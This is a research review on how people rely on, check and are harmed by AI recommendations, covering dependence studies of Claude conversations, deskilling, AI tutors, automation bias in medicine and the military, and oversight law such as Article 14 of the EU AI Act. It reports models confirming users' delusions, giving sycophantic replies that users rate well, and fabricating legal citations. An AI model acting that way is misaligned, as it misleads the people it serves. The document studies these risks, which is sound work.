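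These categories are rough. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared chat logs with a national survey of American workers and argue that too many conversations in the logs are assigned to generic activities. More importantly, the logs can't show whether the user checked the answer. After the chat ends, someone who asked for a contract clause may paste it in unread or spend an hour comparing it with the law.

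People may also be using AI for tasks they are poorly placed to check. OpenAI studied more than 1.5 million work messages that Americans sent between April and July 2026, and looked at tasks outside the user's occupation. According to a report by the Chinese news outlet 财联社, *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), OpenAI describes these users as borrowing expertise, since they tend to hand over the task instead of asking how to do it. Workers who had used AI for such a task one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't. This suggests a habit, although some of the gap may exist because some workers' jobs kept requiring the task. These users also asked the AI to check its work slightly more often, but someone without the expertise may not be able to judge that check either.

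### How often users question an answer

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 behaviours it considers signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly or questioning Claude's reasoning. A model classified 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies to refine the work instead of accepting the first response.

That figure overstates how often people refine answers in general, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, leaving out those where the user took the first answer and stopped. People can also refine an answer without considering whether it is true, for example by asking for a shorter email with a friendlier ending.

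Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation partly for this reason, but the result is only a correlation. Longer conversations give people more chances to question the model, and careful people may be more likely both to refine their work and to question the model's reasoning.

The index is more informative about conversations in which Claude made something, such as a document or an app. Users gave more direction in these conversations but questioned the result less:

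| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made something |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Refined the work | +9.7 points |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

A polished document may discourage questions because it looks finished. But people can also test an app by running it or show a draft to a colleague, and neither check would appear in the chat. Anthropic acknowledges both explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them.

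There is some evidence that people improve with experience. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and use case. The longer-term users may have learned what to ask for and how. But people who got poor results early were probably more likely to give up, which would leave the more successful users in the long-term group. To separate learning from this selection effect, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first week, including those who quit.

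### Signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more serious form of dependence. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI could leave users *disempowered*, which they define in three ways:

- *Reality distortion* means that the user comes to hold false beliefs. For example, the model may confirm her theory that relatives are spying on her.
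- *Value judgement distortion* means that her judgements no longer reflect her own values. She may ask whether her partner is "toxic" and adopt the model's verdict.
- *Action distortion* means that she acts against her values, perhaps by sending a break-up message that the model wrote and later feeling that it wasn't her.

The researchers could rarely see whether any of this happened, so they mainly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged this by reading the transcripts and rating the potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines the severe rates that Anthropic published with the rates at which the model found signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user expressing regret:

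| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for action distortion is slightly higher than the severe rate. The column probably omits many cases, because people who regret following a model's advice may never go back and say so.

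"Potential" is a broad term. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who has the potential to disempower patients because she controls their treatment and shapes how they understand their illness. Most patients benefit from seeing her. The severe ratings cover more alarming behaviour, such as a model confirming delusions, but they don't establish that anyone was harmed.

The rates also depend on how accurately the model rates conversations, so their order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact figures. On a four-level scale, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, about 750 of the roughly 1,150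 conversations with that rating would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, since the first screening step discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward.

The comparison between topics is probably more reliable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. An average over all conversations can hide this difference because about 40% of them involved software.

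Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. But the people giving ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users have ordinary failures to complain about, so emotional conversations could make up a growing share of the rated ones without becoming more common overall. The researchers also did not follow individuals over time, so the trend doesn't show that anyone grows more dependent with use.

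Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, much as people in the sycophancy experiments preferred supportive replies. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the model's words or moral verdicts, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore miss harm that users don't recognise.

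Sharma and colleagues also tested whether preference training was likely to make the problem worse. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then picked the reply that scored highest with a model trained to predict people's preferences. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, which suggests that preference training neither strongly encourages such replies nor removes them.

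### How delegation can erode skill

People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and skill fades without use, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. Under the checking rule, this loss of skill could lead to further loss. In the earlier example, when the AI is wrong 15% of the time, a check that finds 60% of errors prevents an expected loss of 9 and costs 5. If the user loses practice and finds only 30% of errors, a check prevents an expected loss of 4.5, which is less than it costs. She would then be right to stop checking, but she would also lose the practice that checking gave her.

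Skill doesn't inevitably decline with long use of AI. People get some practice from reviewing an AI's work, and those who delegate routine work may spend the time on harder problems. Researchers have to measure whether skill declines, ideally by testing long-term users without the AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the rest averaged 67%. The assistant users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

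Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, their experiment is causal evidence that access to it reduced learning. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill programmers most need for catching an AI's errors. But the experiment tested only one short session with an immediate quiz, and the participants had never used the library before, so it doesn't show whether experts lose skills they already have.

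Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or debugging averaged below 40%, while those who asked about concepts, or for explanations of the code they received, averaged 65% or more. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the most curious programmers may have learned more whichever approach they used.

### Doctors before and after an AI aid

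Evidence that experts lose skill comes mainly from a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

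That share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the drop, a few months of part-time use were enough to make experienced doctors perform worse without it.

The study can't establish that cause, because it compares two periods and has no group of doctors who never used AI. The number of examinations also rose between the periods, from 795 to 1,382 including the 734 done with AI, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have held steady or risen. Either the doctors had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

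If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to mark something and searched the screen less actively. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word, since three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise a growth after thousands of examinations. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but nobody has shown how quickly detection recovers.

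### What people say about their own habits

Surveys can cover ordinary work over longer periods, but they record what people think has happened to them. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (CHI 2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were confident in their own. They also described a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

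These answers don't show that AI weakened anyone's ability to think. The survey asked about effort, and people can put in less effort for years without losing the ability to put in more. They may think less about a task because they trust the AI, or they may trust it more with tasks that need little thought. Spending less effort on a routine email is sensible if the email is fine.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model*, use, surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most would not put a model's code into a live product without human review. But about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a model instead.

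The researchers count this preference for the model as overreliance, although people can ask a model first and then reject its wrong answers. Asking the model instead of a colleague could still harm skill in the long run, because junior staff learn a good deal when a colleague explains why a question is the wrong one to ask.

The practitioners' answers about addiction are hard to reconcile. On most of the questions, more than half reported signs such as restlessness without the tool or failed attempts to use it less. But when asked to imagine a day without it, 45 said they would be slower or less efficient, and 35 said it would make little or no difference. De Souza Santos and colleagues give more weight to the written answers and conclude that addiction is marginal. That seems reasonable, but it also casts doubt on the other frequency questions, which used the same scale. The survey was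 not intended to estimate how common these habits are.

In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. This does not contradict Shen and Tamkin's result, because a person may learn about many new subjects with AI while learning less about each, or may finish a task and wrongly believe they understood it. Anthropic cautions that the answers do not rule out a gradual loss of skill.

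### Why three trials of AI tutors disagree

Tutoring is a hard test for the worry about skill, because an AI tutor is meant to leave the student more capable without it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had different results.

In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the tutor did better than about 60% of students without it. The gains were largest among stronger students.

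*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the learning site Khan Academy with and without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Both versions produced small gains, and students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to put the average student with access below about 64% of those without it.

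All three results are causal, but each is the effect of offering one tutor in one setting. The small difference in Tennessee mostly reflects lack of use. If one student in ten used a tutor and gained as much as the students in Sierra Leone, the average gain would be under 0.03 standard deviations, which few trials could detect. The Tennessee result is therefore weak evidence about how the tutor affects students who use it.

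Students not using the tutor can't explain the lower grades at the university. They may have let it do work they would have learned from, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the sessions and could prevent this. Grading could also have affected the university result, since a final grade may combine exams, coursework and an instructor's judgement, while the Sierra Leone trial used test scores. The three trials also differed in the students' ages, subjects and tutors, so supervision is a plausible explanation, but the trials don't isolate its effect. A trial that gave two groups the same tutor, with a teacher directing its use in only one, would test this directly.

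### When losing a skill matters

People have always given up some skills when a tool made them unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

For work, it is more practical to consider how often the tool will be unavailable. Suppose an AI aid raises a doctor's detection rate by five percentage points when it is on, but her rate falls by six points when it is off because she has lost practice. Her patients are better off on average if the aid is on in more than about 55% of examinations. The lost skill does little harm if the aid is almost always on, but if only some clinics can afford it, or it often breaks down, the patients examined without it are worse off while others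 benefit.

This calculation directly measures detection with the aid, so it includes errors that a more practised doctor would have caught. An organisation that compares only the AI's accuracy with its staff's would leave out those errors and overlook people who are still learning. A senior programmer who stops writing routine code can draw on years of experience when she reviews an AI's work, but a new programmer may never gain that experience, and the firm may not notice until its senior staff retire.

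Employers could find out whether using AI has changed people's skills by regularly measuring how they perform without it. The Polish centres could make their comparison because, after introducing the system, they used it on some dates and not on others. A hospital that used its system every day could not tell whether its doctors' unaided performance had changed.

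## Automated recommendations in medicine, the military, courts and public agencies

People at work rarely choose the conditions under which they check an AI. Their employer decides how many cases they must finish, what information they see, who has to approve an override and who answers for a mistake. In terms of the checking rule, the employer largely sets how much time and effort a check takes, how likely it is to find an error and how much of the loss falls on the person checking.

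Suppose a benefits officer has six hours to decide 60 cases. Accepting the software's recommendation takes her four minutes, but rejecting it takes 20, because she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. Accepting every recommendation would leave her two hours, enough time to reject seven of them instead. If the software is wrong in nine cases, she can't correct them all, even if she spots every one. A second officer would solve this problem, but a warning about automation bias would not. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely.

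Blame can have a similar effect. Suppose a bad outcome brings the officer ten units of blame if she overrode the software and two if she followed it. To minimise her expected blame, she should override a recommendation only when she is more than 83% sure that it is wrong, compared with 50% if the blame were equal. Her decisions would look like automation bias even if she judged the software's accuracy perfectly. An employer who punished staff only for following bad recommendations would instead get many needless overrides.

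### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases where people hold a human operator responsible for an accident although she had limited control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in these cases the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but the design of the aircraft contributed to it. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the nose was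 so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus also knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish traces part of the blame to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is by definition the only part of the system that can have failed.

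Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician a reading of no dose. Newspapers and courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of seeing the fault and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

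In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, and within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then found, in a preliminary report, that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. In its final report in 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency. Shortly before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

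The driver neglected her job, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given one person a monitoring task that people were known to do badly, and the company had far more power than she did to change that arrangement. Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents, so it doesn't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

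### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Medicine provides the best experiments on professionals doing their own work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They received suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

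| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The AI's first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Someone who initially expected about one answer in ten to be wrong, as in the earlier example, would have lowered that estimate to 5% after those ten mammograms. The error rate then rose to 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study also did not compare these results with those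 of radiologists reading without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged anyway.

A later experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did include that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Readers made errors of omission when the tool missed cancers. The median share of these 14 cancers that they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

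Eye-tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47 before. This change was small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The tool's false alarms did less harm. In healthy cases where it wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without AI. The marks came with suspicion scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have flagged. In one healthy case where the tool's highest score was 35%, six of the ten readers flagged something without AI, but only two did with it.

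The test was much harder than ordinary screening. Two thirds of the cases had cancer, and the tool missed 14 of those 40. The results show how readers respond when the tool fails, but not whether using it in a clinic would cause them to miss more cancers than it helped them find.

### Radiologists who underused good predictions

Radiologists can also rely too little on an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI estimated the probability of each of several conditions, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists.

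Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although their estimates moved towards those predictions. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, which shows that the radiologists had access to useful information that the AI lacked. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and already confident ones less accurate.

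Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the double counting that Kong and colleagues modelled. In theory, double counting can make a person's decisions worse than they would be without the AI, while giving the AI too little weight can't do so alone.

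The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually leave each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. For example, the AI might clear X-rays when it predicts almost no chance of disease, while a radiologist reads the uncertain ones. This would prevent double counting, but nobody would catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone.

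No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so the researchers judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist who noticed something that all five had missed would count as wrong.

These results are compatible with the mammography experiments, because a radiologist can follow some bad advice and still give good advice too little weight. Dratsch's and Chen's teams reported what happened when the AI was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all its predictions.

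### Doctors with flawed advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

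Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the flawed cases would be about 28 points. The effect of reading flawed advice may be larger still, because only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

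The doctors in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice from the AI after training. Every group had training and worked with AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI or how much the training helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a possible remedy in a trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

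Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The ratings may have worked unusually well here because the researchers had planted the errors. There is no particular reason to expect other models to share a planted mistake, but they may well share one that ChatGPT makes by itself. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

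### The screening trial in which AI support worked

The strongest evidence that professionals can work well with an AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for almost 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned each woman to Sweden's standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one supported by AI.

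The AI-supported procedure changed how radiologists divided their attention. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
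2. Radiologists could see the score, but they first read the images without the AI's marks. They then saw marks on suspicious areas, if there were any.
3. The AI showed marks only on examinations that scored 8 or more, about 30% of the total, to avoid distracting radiologists and causing false alarms.
4. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read examinations alone.
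5. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% for risk unless the AI was obviously wrong. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, the number of readings fell by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether this would lead radiologists to miss more cancers, so they counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even an 18% increase would be within the 20% that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

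Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, and cleared the same share of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% rise in cancers detected. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. In the first analysis, radiologists with AI support found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, while those without it found 38. Two Italian experts quoted by Springer Medicine said it was important to find out whether this reflected overdiagnosis.

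This success is surprising after the mammography experiments, because the procedure seems likely to cause errors of omission. Most examinations had only one reader, who knew that the AI had rated them low or intermediate risk. One explanation is that the AI rarely gave a cancer a low score. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, whereas the tool in the Nottingham experiment missed 35% of the cancers. Reading the images before seeing any marks may also have helped, as answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

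The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show which part mattered most. It also doesn't show that the radiologists were free of automation bias. They may have missed some cancers because of low scores but found more because of high ones. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out that the trial involved one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also didn't test whether these radiologists could still read as well without AI, the worry the Polish colonoscopy study raised.

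*PRAIM Studie* reports a similar benefit in a larger German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. This is weaker evidence than MASAI, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI and may have used it for different kinds of cases.

### The Patriot missile cases

The American soldiers who operated Patriot air defence missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had much less time than radiologists, who can usually take another look at an image. The Patriot system tracks flying objects with radar, classifies them and can either recommend that its crew fire or fire automatically.

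On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

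The board found causes beyond the crew's decision. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were much broader than necessary in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and taught them little about identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

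Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust its software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was designed to face. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very small rate of misidentification could kill friendly pilots. The Patriots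 performed well against the missiles, so simply telling crews to distrust the system could also have led to deaths.

### Soldiers, civilians and knowledge of AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it in a military setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst.

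People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make some people rely on it too much. The experiment can't establish this, because participants already differed in knowledge and may have differed in other ways. They were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

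*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with a sample from the United States Military Academy. The military sample had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making, including training specific to AI. That is plausible, but the academy also selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before their training. It is also easier to show good judgement in an experiment than when a missile appears to be a minute away. The paper acknowledges that automation bias is only one risk, and that some failures would come from decisions made much higher in a military organisation.

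Governments usually address these risks by promising to keep humans involved. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed more broadly that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks included this. Even a written promise would need to define involvement, since humans were involved in both Patriot cases and the crew decided to fire in the first one.

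### Lawyers and judges

Lawyers who file invented citations usually had time to check them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, which held more than 500 cases from around the world by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves rather than lawyers. The database can't be used to calculate how often filings contain fabrications, because it omits those that nobody caught and doesn't count the far larger number of filings without any.

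Fines may do little to deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. If a lawyer thinks there is one chance in 100 that an unchecked brief will lead to a $2,500 fine, like the one in *Leiske v. Kidd*, the expected cost is $25, much less than an hour of his time is worth. Public embarrassment and the loss of clients are probably stronger deterrents.

The lawyer in that case chose to use AI and could have looked up the cases it cited, so he does not fit Elish's description of someone blamed for a system he couldn't control. The description would have fit better if the court had punished the junior attorney or the paralegal.

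Virginia gives judges a risk score to help them decide which offenders could safely avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences but that judges often went against them, especially by being lenient with young defendants. The scores produced no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending. The judges underrelied on the tool by its own standard, but it estimates only the risk of reoffending. A judge may agree with that estimate and still give a young defendant a lighter sentence, believing that young people deserve less punishment.

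### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether public employees notice an algorithm's mistakes in their ordinary work. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to open an investigation with the help of a tool that uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores.

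Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the tool had changed the staff's decisions, but that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This evidence is encouraging because the errors were real and the staff did not know that researchers would study them. The staff also had independent information from the caller, while the tool relied on records. But they missed some errors, and the study covers one agency soon after it adopted the tool. Staff who had used a reliable version for ten years might check it less.

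The result also shows why an agency should be careful about making overrides difficult. Requiring a supervisor's approval can prevent arbitrary decisions, but every extra step makes it harder to correct the tool. If the county had made its scores binding, staff would have had to follow the faulty scores in those cases.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in medicine, hiring, policing, courts and decisions about public benefits. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

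Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
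- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

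Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Organisations should therefore check the amended law for when they have to comply, rather than rely on the dates in the original text.

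It is unusual for a law to name automation bias, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still did worse with flawed advice. In Skitka's flight simulation, teaching people about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who argue that the Act does not adequately address the problem. The other items on Article 14's list may help more, especially the power to override the system. But the article sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on caseloads, so an organisation could give its staff too little time to use that power.

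### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used by governments. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments want to use algorithms in decisions where mistakes can do serious harm, such as sentencing or welfare. They answer concerns about these mistakes by promising that a person will oversee the algorithm.
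2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do this. They follow wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and often can't tell which is which.
3. The promise therefore gives false reassurance. It makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt one that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.
4. When something goes wrong, responsibility shifts from the officials who chose the algorithm, and the company that sold it, to the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

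In the last step, policy creates a moral crumple zone. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Oversight may work if people have enough time, useful information and the authority to disagree. The Allegheny staff had information that the tool lacked and could override it, though they sometimes needed approval. The MASAI radiologists were experienced, first saw the images without the AI's marks, and could consult colleagues about difficult cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but had only about a minute to decide and a poor view of the airspace. Many of the experiments in which oversight failed also gave people no independent way to find the correct answer,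 so they don't show that oversight would fail under better conditions.

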